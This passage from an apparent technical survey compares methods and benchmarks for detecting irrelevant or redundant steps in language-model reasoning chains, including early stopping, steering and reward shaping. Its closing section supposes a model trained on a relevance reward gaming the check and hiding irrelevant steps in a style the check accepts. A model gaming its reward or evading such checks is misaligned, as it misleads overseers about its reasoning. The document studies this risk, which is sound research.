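| CAID | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 52 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 66 | 73 | 79 | 48 | 15 | 96 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 78 | 73 | 76 | 38 | 3 | 91 |

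The first three evaluators are process reward models trained to judge correctness, and irrelevance hardly affects their judgments. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B even kept irrelevant steps slightly more often than the original ones. ReasonEval, whose training data include a label for correct steps that make no progress, did far better. But it kept most duplicates, so repetition is not easier for every kind of detector to catch.

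CAID kept only 16% of the irrelevant steps, but it also left only about half of the original steps untouched. A rule that rejected every step would keep no irrelevant steps, so the two columns need to be read together. On irrelevant steps, ReasonEval-34B did better than CAID in both columns, and ReasonEval-7B caught about as many as CAID while keeping 96% of the original steps.

Lee and Yu argue that CAID is strict about wordiness rather than wrong. Of the original steps that it flagged, it marked almost all for merging rather than deletion. They conclude that human-written solutions contain many steps that could be shorter, such as a sentence that describes a multiplication before carrying it out. (Their count of flagged steps covers about 36% of all the original steps in the benchmark, while the reported rates imply nearly half, so the breakdown may be incomplete.)

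If merging is harmless to a useful step because its content survives, an irrelevant remark may also survive merging. Yet the benchmark counts merging a planted step as a success, and much of CAID's success with irrelevant remarks came from its measure of change in context, which can mark a step only for merging. Deleting the steps with little change in context lowered accuracy, so a flag from CAID is not good evidence that a solution can do without the step.

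### Redundancy in harder solutions

*PRMBench* uses longer and harder solutions. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce several kinds of errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The full set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. Two of its nine categories concern useless steps. Redundancy covers any step that could be removed without affecting the solution, including irrelevant steps. Circular logic covers reasoning that loops back to an earlier step. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

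PRMScore, which runs from 0 to 100, averages two F1 scores, one for finding bad steps and one for recognising good ones. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of targets found.

| Evaluator | Redundancy | Circular logic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 |
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 50.1 |
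| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 |

Song and colleagues' random-guessing baseline of 50 is too high for redundancy if the two F1 scores have equal weight. The chains in this category average 15.3 steps, of which 2 are bad. Tossing a coin for each step would score about 42, and calling every step correct would score about 47. The Qwen evaluators therefore score close to what one could get without looking for redundancy. Across all error types, several evaluators are strongly biased towards judging steps correct. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the bad ones.

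Retraining process reward models has helped little with redundancy so far. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), training on paired solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's redundancy score only from 49.1 to 52.5, while its circular logic score rose from 55.0 to 63.2. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) trained the same model on different data and reports an increase in redundancy score from 49.0 to 50.6.

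Like the paper, the public PRMBench leaderboard ranks Gemini 2.0 Thinking first for redundancy, but it scores the reward model Skywork-PRM-7B at 35.7, compared with 56.4 in the paper. This gap is larger than most differences between models and may come from different ways of running the evaluator or turning its scores into verdicts.

The general language models in the table all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Newer results come from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the same design to clinical reasoning and has 6,500 test questions. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4, had an overall PRMScore of 75.4. Redundancy was one of the two hardest categories for the frontier models.

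Part of this difficulty may come from how the benchmark defines an error. The task counts a step as wrong if it contains a factual mistake or flawed logic, contradicts the case, or lacks a prerequisite. This definition doesn't cover a true but redundant step, so a model that followed it closely would accept such a step and lose points. Process reward models face the same problem on PRMBench, because their developers trained them to approve correct steps. A low redundancy score is evidence that such a model is a poor tool for finding useless steps, but not that it judges correctness badly.

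The medical results for redundancy also reflect other kinds of error, because a damaged chain can contain up to three kinds and the category score covers every step of any chain with a redundant step.

### Rare steps and false alarms

Benchmark makers can plant as many irrelevant steps as they want, but Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues found very few in real chains (*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, 2024). Their dataset, REVEAL, has 1,002 answers from three language models to questions about general knowledge, sports and rough estimates. Annotators, five per chain, labelled 98.6% of the 3,360 steps relevant, which leaves about 47 irrelevant ones.

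When Jacovi and colleagues asked language models to find irrelevant steps, every model defaulted to labeling all steps relevant. That label is correct for 98.6% of steps but identifies no irrelevant ones, so the researchers left out the relevance results. With only 47 irrelevant steps, any estimate would also be uncertain. If a detector found 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way.

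Rarity is a more serious problem when someone uses a detector. Suppose that 2% of steps are irrelevant, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the relevant steps. In 1,000 steps, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 irrelevant ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 relevant ones. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{18}{18+49} \approx 27\%.$$

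Catching the last two irrelevant steps would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 29%. The detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8% for half of its flags to be correct.

ReasonEval-34B had the best result on RIV-GSM8K. It caught 97% of the irrelevant steps and wrongly flagged 9% of the original ones. Planted irrelevant steps made up 44% of the steps in the chains used for this result, so about 90% of its flags were right. But if only 2% of steps were irrelevant and the detector had the same error rates, about 18% of its flags would be right.

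The 2% figure is realistic, since GPT-4o found similarly few irrelevant steps in the image tests by Jiang and colleagues. Broader definitions of surplus give much higher rates, which largely removes the problem of false flags outnumbering correct ones. If half the steps were surplus, about 95% of the flags from a detector with the same error rates would be correct. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of bad steps in the test is also reported.

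### Predicting wrong answers from several chains

Another way to test a detector is to see whether it predicts wrong answers, which requires no step labels. Xu, Diao and colleagues built the R2PE benchmark for this in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* It contains about 38,300 questions and claims, with answers from six language models on eight datasets. For each one, a model wrote five chains, and the most common answer became the final one. The detector has to predict whether that final answer is wrong. About 47% of the final answers are wrong, so the two classes are nearly balanced.

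The baseline simply counts how many of the five chains agree. Xu and colleagues add a comparison of the text. For each sentence in one chain, an entailment model looks for the sentence in another chain that best supports it, scored as the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction. The lowest of these scores becomes the score for that pair of chains:

$$\text{score}(R_k, R_l) = \min_j \max_i \big[\text{ent}(a_i, b_j) - \text{con}(a_i, b_j)\big],$$

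where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are sentences in chains $R_k$ and $R_l$. The method averages this over all pairs and combines the result with the count of matching answers.

Adding the text raised the F1 score by 5.1 points on average. Averaged over all thresholds, the improvement was about 3 points, so part of the F1 gain may come from the threshold each method used. In one example, GPT-4 had to give the nationality of an actor who played a hostage taker. Four of the five chains answered "American" but disagreed about who the actor was, and the correct answer was "Canadian". Counting answers would accept "American", but comparing the chains reveals the disagreement.

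This is evidence that the text of several chains contains some information about whether their answer is wrong. But the score measures disagreement between chains, so it doesn't show that irrelevant steps predict wrong answers. For example, five chains could all include the irrelevant step about Doe's bill and still agree perfectly.

The score can also penalise harmless extra material. On one set of questions, Xu and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 53 correct, consistent answers. It flagged 14 because only some chains included correct extra information, 14 because the chains had real conflicts despite the correct answer, 18 because the entailment model made mistakes, and 7 because the chains used different valid solutions. On the same questions, the method caught 68 wrong answers that counting had missed.

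### Will the results carry over?

Planted steps may be easier to recognise than natural ones, since they come from a different writer or follow a fixed rule. RIV-GSM8K partly controls for this because GPT-4o wrote both its paraphrases and its irrelevant remarks. ReasonEval-34B kept 73% of the paraphrases and only 3% of the remarks, so it wasn't simply rejecting GPT-4o's style. It could still have recognised the remarks by their content, since many comment on the problem instead of calculating anything, for example by praising the "elegance in the problem structure". The result doesn't show that ReasonEval would also catch a calculation like Doe's bill, which looks like an ordinary step.

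ReasonEval's much weaker score for redundancy on PRMBench is a reason for caution. The two tests differ in difficulty, scoring and the kinds of unnecessary steps they include, so it's unclear which difference matters most. PRMBench might even favour ReasonEval, because its solutions come from the training and test portions of PRM800K, and ReasonEval was trained on PRM800K labels.

Training a detector on planted errors makes a good score harder to interpret. Golovneva and colleagues trained an embedding model to distinguish sound chains from chains with planted errors. On planted errors in ASDIV, a set of one-step arithmetic problems, this raised the best similarity-based result from 0.52 to 0.88. But on human-labelled chains, ordinary embedding models did better than the trained one in four of five datasets.

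Such training can transfer. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on their dataset of medical errors, and without further training it scored higher on PRMBench than six of nine reward models trained on mathematics. But that score combines all error types, so it gives little evidence of how well the model detects irrelevant steps.

The short chains in these benchmarks are a bigger gap in the evidence. Chains average 3.4 steps in REVEAL, about 4.4 in the original solutions of RIV-GSM8K, and 13.4 in PRMBench, while reasoning models can write hundreds of steps or more. At a false alarm rate of 5% per step, a detector raises a false alarm in about one in six chains of 3.4 steps, but raises about 50 in a single chain of 1,000 steps.

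These tests also leave out material found in long chains. PRMBench starts from correct solutions, so it has few of the abandoned approaches and repeated checks that are common in a reasoning model's chain. A detector might flag an odd remark among four straightforward calculations but still be unable to distinguish a reasonable failed attempt from a real distraction. Planting one bad step doesn't test for drift over several steps either. Tests against rollouts use long chains, but they measure whether a step changes the answer, not whether it is relevant to the question.

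Disagreement about labels limits even a well-designed test. In REVEAL, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 on whether a source supports a step and 0.46 on whether the step follows logically. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Jacovi and colleagues give no alpha for relevance, but 23% of the 52 disputed logic steps they examined involved a dispute about relevance. Physicians who labelled erroneous steps for Zheng and colleagues agreed more often, with a kappa (a similar measure) of 0.69.

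Both benchmarks also exclude difficult cases. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because annotators disagreed too much about at least one step. Zheng and colleagues accepted physicians' corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them, which eliminated 1,600 of 14,982 candidates. The remaining labels are cleaner, but detectors in use will also encounter ambiguous steps.

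When a label is rare, two people can agree on most steps overall but disagree on many of the steps that either of them gives that label. Suppose each calls 20 of 1,000 steps irrelevant, but they agree on only 10 of them. They give the same label to 98% of the steps, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49.

Even careful annotators can make a good detector look poor. If 20 of 1,000 steps are irrelevant and the annotators find all of them, but also mislabel 2% of the relevant steps, they add about 20 false labels. A perfect detector would then seem to miss half of the irrelevant steps.

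## Using the checks to improve answers

A check that misjudges many individual steps can still be useful if its scores help produce better answers or shorter chains. Developers can use the scores to choose between finished chains, edit a chain, stop it early, adjust the model's internal state while it writes, or train the model differently. Most of these methods mainly improve either the answers or the chain length.

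### Choosing among finished chains

The least intrusive way to use a check is to choose among chains without changing their text. A model answers the same question many times, the check scores each chain, and the answer comes from the chain with the best score. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* tested this with Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, sampling 40 chains per problem. Falcon also judged whether each step was relevant and consistent with earlier steps. A perplexity score favoured chains whose wording was predictable to the model, and a program checked the arithmetic in mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four of the nine datasets.

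| Chain chosen by | GSM8K | SVAMP (arithmetic) | CommonsenseQA | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 29.2 | 38.8 | 47.9 | 58.7 |
| Relevance | 33.4 | 47.0 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Consistency | 33.5 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 49.2 |
| Low perplexity | 41.5 | 53.9 | 51.4 | 73.4 |
| All checks | 45.9 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 64.0 |

Choosing chains by relevance beat choosing at random on eight of the nine datasets. The exception was the coin-flip puzzles, where the judge undervalued steps in which nobody flips the coin, and choosing by relevance lowered the score by 5 points. Averaged over all nine datasets, relevance gained 3.4 points, while perplexity, which needs no judge, gained 11.5. Combining every check gained only about 1.4 points more than taking the chain with the lowest perplexity.

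A random chain is also a weak baseline, because anyone who has sampled 40 chains can take a vote among their answers instead. The cleanest comparison used the same sets of chains with and without weighting each vote by the chain's scores. Weighting did better in 78 of 81 cases, though the paper calls the improvement slight. In another comparison, voting among up to ten high-scoring chains did better than voting among up to ten random ones, but finding the high-scoring chains required generating and checking all 40.

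A system can start choosing between chains before they are complete. Scoring only the first two steps improved the choice on all nine datasets, so a system could drop weak chains early and save some computation.

Prasad and colleagues used their correctness and information-gain scores in the same way. They sampled 20 chains per GSM8K problem from FLAN-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, and chose the chain with the best combined rank. Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 20.5%. Choosing by information gain alone gave 18.7%, and choosing by the best group of ROSCOE scores gave 19.0%.

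The 17.3% comes from greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single chain and always takes the most likely next token. The experiment included no comparison with picking one of the same 20 chains at random or taking a majority vote among them. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, each of these accuracies would have a standard error of about 1 point, so the 1.4-point improvement from information gain could be due to chance.

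Strong models now solve nearly all grade-school problems, so both experiments are mainly of historical interest, but selection is still used on harder tasks. For numerical fact-checking, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to pick one of several chains, partly as a remedy for reasoning that focuses on a side aspect of the claim. The remedy was incomplete, because splitting claims into sub-questions still made the verifier's results slightly worse.

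No selection method can help when every chain makes the same mistake. If all 40 chains apply the discount to all twelve of Mr. Benson's tickets, 456 dollars is the only answer available to select, even with a perfect check.

### Shortening a finished chain

Lee and Yu tested whether a chain needs the steps that their CAID signals flag. Their procedure, PACE, starts from a complete chain written by Llama-3.1-8B. It deletes or merges the flagged steps according to CAID, removes the stated final answer, and has Llama answer again from what remains.

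PACE cut tokens by 31% on GSM8K, 53% on the commonsense questions of StrategyQA and 44% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Accuracy changed by −0.9, −0.4 and +0.9 points. The GSM8K results also include several simpler ways of shortening the chain:

| Change to the chain | Steps removed | Tokens removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Delete 30% of steps at random | 30.0% | 21.4% | 76.9% |
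| Delete 50% of steps at random | 50.0% | 32.9% | 66.7% |
| Delete near-repeats | 15.5% | 7.4% | 84.5% |
| Also delete steps far from the question | 17.1% | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| Also delete wordy steps | 21.7% | 20.1% | 84.5% |
| Also delete low-progress steps | 72.5% | 11.2% | 76.7% |
| PACE (delete some, merge others) | 53.5% | 31.1% | 81.1% |

Randomly deleting half the steps cost 15.3 points, so PACE clearly does more than take advantage of chains where any step could be removed. But the comparison favours PACE, which mostly rewrites steps instead of deleting them, and a rewritten step can keep its numbers. Merging random steps would have been a fairer control. It would also have shown how much of the result comes from the language model that merges the steps, since that model could repair or complete the reasoning as it rewrites.

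Deleting steps far from the question removed another 1.6% of the steps, and the number of correct answers fell by one out of 1,319. CAID's similarity threshold finds few such steps in these chains, so the experiment gives no reason to expect better answers from removing irrelevant steps. The improvement of 2.4 points came from deleting near-repeats. If accuracy matters more than length, stopping after the wordy steps is better than running full PACE, because accuracy is 3.4 points higher with about two thirds of the token savings.

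Deleting low-progress steps, which barely change the context, left accuracy 5.4 points below the original. Lee and Yu suggest that these steps connect other parts of the reasoning, which is why PACE merges them. Oddly, deleting these steps removed 72.5% of all steps but saved fewer tokens than removing 21.7%. This may be because the token count includes the text Llama writes when it answers again, where it may have redone some of the deleted work.

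Lee and Yu also tested the same procedure with two process reward models in place of CAID. These saved only 6% to 7% of tokens, which is expected because they approve nearly every correct step. Accuracy was 83.0% with one model and 79.8% with the other.

None of this shows that Llama could have reasoned without the missing steps. In the ticket chain, step 3 works out a discount of 4 dollars and step 4 calculates 480 − 4 = 476. Once both steps are written, deleting step 3 does no harm, even if the final 476 is deleted too, because "480 − 4" still contains the result of step 3. A model that had skipped step 3 might have written a different number in step 4.

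PACE doesn't reduce the computation needed for the current answer either. Llama first writes the whole chain, and the scoring, merging and second answer all require more computation. Lee and Yu recommend PACE for preparing training data or for shortening text that a model will reread. Testing whether a model can answer without the steps requires preventing it from writing them.

### Stopping the chain early

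Stopping early can save a lot of computation. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* estimates that five open reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. That point is easy to find once the chain is complete, but not while the model is still generating it, because the answer may still change.

Simple rules for when to stop reasoning often accept a wrong answer. One rule prompts the model for a trial answer after each step and stops once the model gives that answer a probability of more than 95%. The first answer to pass this threshold was wrong 44% of the time. Another rule stops when the model gives the same trial answer three times in a row, and that answer was wrong 64% of the time.

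Some of those chains would have failed anyway, but the full chain reached the correct answer after 42% of the wrong stops under the first rule and 55% under the second. Multiplying these averages suggests that roughly 19% and 35% of all stops, respectively, would have replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one. A model can repeat a wrong answer several times just before it finds the mistake.

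PUMA, the method the paper proposes, first checks whether the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. A small embedding model compares each new step with the one before it and flags the step if their cosine similarity is above 0.35. PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer only at flagged steps. It stops the reasoning if two flagged steps in a row give the same answer, the model's confidence is above 98% at the first, and confidence drops by no more than three percentage points at the second. A fallback rule stops chains of more than 50 steps that keep repeating themselves, and requires only 80% confidence.

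On the ticket problem, a model might reach 476 dollars, restate it, and then subtract 4 from 480 again. PUMA would probably flag the last two steps, get 476 both times, and end the chain there.

Across five models and five sets of problems, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Problems | R1-Distill-7B | Nemotron-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
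|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| OlympiadBench | −2.0 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| AIME 2025 | +3.4 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | +10.0 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| Average | +2.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Tokens saved | 35.6% | 20.1% | 28.2% |

The paper attributes the higher averages to PUMA keeping some chains from drifting away from a correct answer. But the average gives each test set equal weight, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the models' gains of three, one and two problems there have a large effect on it. Without that set, the average changes would be about +0.3, −0.4 and −0.8 points. All three models lost a little on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which are much larger. PUMA saves a good deal of text and loses a little accuracy, and the evidence that it also improves answers is weak.

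The savings also make the model finish sooner, even though repeatedly interrupting it for trial answers could have offset them. The 7-billion-parameter model finished 1.40 times as fast on average and a 14-billion-parameter one 1.28 times as fast.

The quality of the detector matters more than the idea of measuring similarity. The researchers created about 700,000 training examples for their detector by having one language model label pairs of steps as new or redundant and another rewrite useful steps as empty ones. They then swapped in other detectors and left the rest of PUMA unchanged. The averages below cover the two smaller models in the previous table.

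| Detector | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained embedding model | +1.3 | 27.9% |
| Same model without the training | −3.1 to −3.7 | about 42% |
| Entailment by a prompted language model | −1.1 | 8.2% |
| Entailment by a trained language model | −3.8 | 39.9% |

These detectors stop chains at different rates, so part of the loss from the untrained embedding comes from stopping sooner. Another test in the paper partly controls for this. When PUMA ran without any detector and asked for a trial answer after every step, R1-Distill-7B lost 1.9 points and saved 46.0% of its tokens. Plain similarity from the untrained embedding was no better than having no detector, since the model lost 2.9 to 4.1 points and saved about as many tokens.

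Comparing each step with the whole chain instead of only the previous step also made the results worse, turning the gain of 1.3 points into a loss of 2.4. A step can resemble something much earlier and still move the solution forward.

PUMA can detect repetition but not irrelevance, because its detector classifies a sudden change of subject as progress. A chain that produces a high-confidence answer for p(6) when the question asks for p(8) would also pass the confidence test, so PUMA would return the wrong answer sooner.

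The fallback is less risky than it sounds, because in 53% to 68% of the cases where it ended a chain, the answer was wrong both with PUMA and with the full chain. This fits the earlier finding that very long chains on hard problems rarely succeed.

### Steering the model's activations

Another method, called steering, changes the model's activations, the internal values that encode the text so far, while it writes. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that separates one kind of behaviour from another, usually by subtracting the average activations for bad examples from the average for good ones. Adding the resulting vector during generation should push the model towards the good behaviour.

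Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this to drift in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*. They analysed thousands of reasoning paths and use "reasoning drift" to mean that a model becomes locked into a flawed pattern of reasoning. Some patterns were common to the models they studied, and others were specific to one model. Their method builds a library of vectors by contrasting transitions between the functions that steps serve, then applies them as the chain unfolds. They report higher accuracy, including on tasks unlike those used to build the library.

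A model can follow a flawed pattern in this sense without leaving the subject. For example, it could get stuck recalculating Benson's discount even though every sentence is about the question. The method is therefore better evidence that one can influence how a model moves between kinds of reasoning than that one can bring it back to a question it has drifted from.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that a simple classifier can detect failures in multi-step reasoning from the model's activations, but using this signal to steer the model did not correct them. One intervention lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the information associated with failure lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas ten random erasures changed it by only +0.3 on average, so the erased information was evidently useful to the model.

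The classifier was more helpful for deciding when not to answer. Given one failed and one successful response, it ranked them correctly about 61% of the time. This was better than five standard measures of uncertainty, but not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Timing could explain some of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues adjust the steering as the model writes, while the unsuccessful study used fixed vectors. But a rule for when to steer has to work on the text it is applied to. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) built such a rule for a task of identifying logical fallacies. The rule fired on 98% of tokens, so it steered almost constantly, and every variant made both tested models worse. The researchers had built the rule from short concluding sentences, and it classified almost any other text as needing correction.

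The same work had one clear success. Removing a direction associated with how believable a conclusion sounds raised Qwen3's accuracy to 100% on a set of syllogisms when the examples used to find the direction came from the same kind of text as the task. Steering can evidently fix a narrow, well-identified fault, but these results conflict on whether a vector found on one kind of problem helps on another.

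*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar) combines steering with backtracking. The method monitors one layer of the model for an abrupt reversal in the direction of the activations, and also tracks a signal based on the model's uncertainty. When both appear, it returns to an earlier point in the chain and adds a correcting vector before the model continues. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% on MATH-500. The slightly smaller R1-Distill-7B scores 90.0% on the same problems with an ordinary chain, so the result is weak evidence of what the method would add to a reasoning model.

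A reversal can also correct a mistake. If a chain has been applying the discount to all twelve tickets and then returns to the condition about the tenth, undoing that change would restore the error. Any method that intervenes at sudden changes of direction needs evidence that it preserves the helpful ones.

### Training with credit for parts of a chain

Training can change which steps a model writes. The usual method, GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1, gives every token of a response the same credit. If a chain reaches the correct answer of 476 dollars and then changes it to 456, GRPO penalises the correct solution along with the mistake.

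Lee and colleagues, whose definition of answer drift appeared earlier, designed a method called DASH to separate the two. It cuts a chain at each point where the model commits to an answer and compares each of those answers with the correct one. If $A$ is the credit that GRPO would give the whole response, a token in a segment between two answers receives

$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A| \cdot d & \text{if the segment ends on a correct answer,} \\ -|A| \cdot w(t) & \text{if it ends on a wrong one.} \end{cases}$$

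The weight $d$ starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model reconfirms the same correct answer. The weight $w(t)$ grows from 1 to at most 3 as a wrong segment continues. If the chain later drifts, the text before the first answer gets positive credit, but only a tenth of the usual amount. Drifting chains also get a partial reward, which is larger if the drift is short, so they rank between correct chains and those that never found the answer.

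Suppose $A$ is −0.58 and the ticket chain reaches 476, rechecks it, and then changes its answer to 456. GRPO gives every token −0.58. DASH gives the original solution about +0.06 and the recheck +0.58, while the change to 456 starts at −0.58 and falls to −1.74. Read literally, the formula rewards the first recheck about ten times as much as the solution it confirms, which is strange for a method meant to reduce overthinking.

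The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 16,500 mathematics problems. They compared GRPO with DR-GRPO, a variant that removes a length bias, and with a version that gives a bonus to short correct chains. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
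| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH added 0.5 points to GRPO and 1.3 to DR-GRPO. It also added 1.5 points for an OLMo-3 model and 4.1 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so it fairly consistently improves scores. One would expect the largest benefit on AIME 2025, where Lee and colleagues find the highest rate of drift from correct to wrong answers. DASH helped GRPO there but lowered DR-GRPO's score by 2.8 points.

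The partial reward for drifting chains contributed more than any other component. Without it, the average for GRPO with DASH fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the untrained model's score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving some credit to a chain that reached the right answer before drifting away from it.

These gains in accuracy did not come with shorter reasoning. Correct chains from the model trained with DASH contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as those from plain GRPO (0.92 per chain, compared with 0.47), and Lee and colleagues describe the reasoning as longer but more productive. Rewarding short reasoning can easily remove the checking that hard problems need, and the brevity bonus lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 2 points below that of the untrained model.

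If an irrelevant step such as Doe's bill comes before a correct answer, DASH gives it the same credit as the steps around it, so DASH doesn't penalise irrelevance itself.

PUMA's stopping points can also serve as training data. Training on them comes closer to testing whether a model can do without the later text. The researchers trained R1-Distill-7B in several ways, then tested it without PUMA on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond.

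| Model | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.0% | 0% |
| Imitating chains cut at PUMA's stopping points | 66.9% | 19.3% |
| Imitating chains cut at fixed intervals | 54.1% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.8% | −3.4% |
| GRPO with PUMA's stopping points | 67.0% | 34.9% |

Where the cut falls clearly matters, since cutting at fixed intervals lowered the score by almost 9 points. The best version matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy while producing about a third less text than the original model. Its lead over ordinary GRPO comes from solving two more problems on AIME 2024, and ordinary GRPO did better on both of the other sets, so it wasn't reliably more accurate. All the training problems were mathematical, so the reduction in text may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

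### Rewarding relevance directly

A relevance check could also be part of the reward. Luo and colleagues propose something related for video, where they found models reasoning from events that never happened. They add a reward for reasoning that refers to evidence in the video. This discourages invented evidence, but a step can cite something real and still not help, like the orange blanket in the question about puppies.

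A model trained on any such reward may learn to pass the check without making its steps more relevant. DeepSeek-AI avoided trained graders for this reason. If the reward were similarity to the question, the model could begin every step with "Since Mr. Benson bought 12 tickets at 40 dollars each", and the step about Doe's bill would score even higher than it does now. If the reward were information gain towards the chain's own answer, the model could state an answer in the first sentence and collect nearly all the gain there, whether or not the answer was right. If the reward came from a judge, adding a phrase that explains why the step matters might be enough to earn it.

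Training of this kind could also teach the model to write irrelevant steps in a style that the check accepts, which would make them harder to find. The check would then flag fewer irrelevant steps even if the model wrote just as many. Lee and colleagues avoid this by leaving their counts of hedging, repetition and abandoned approaches out of the reward. They use the counts only to examine the trained model, so a fall in the counts is still evidence that the reasoning has changed.
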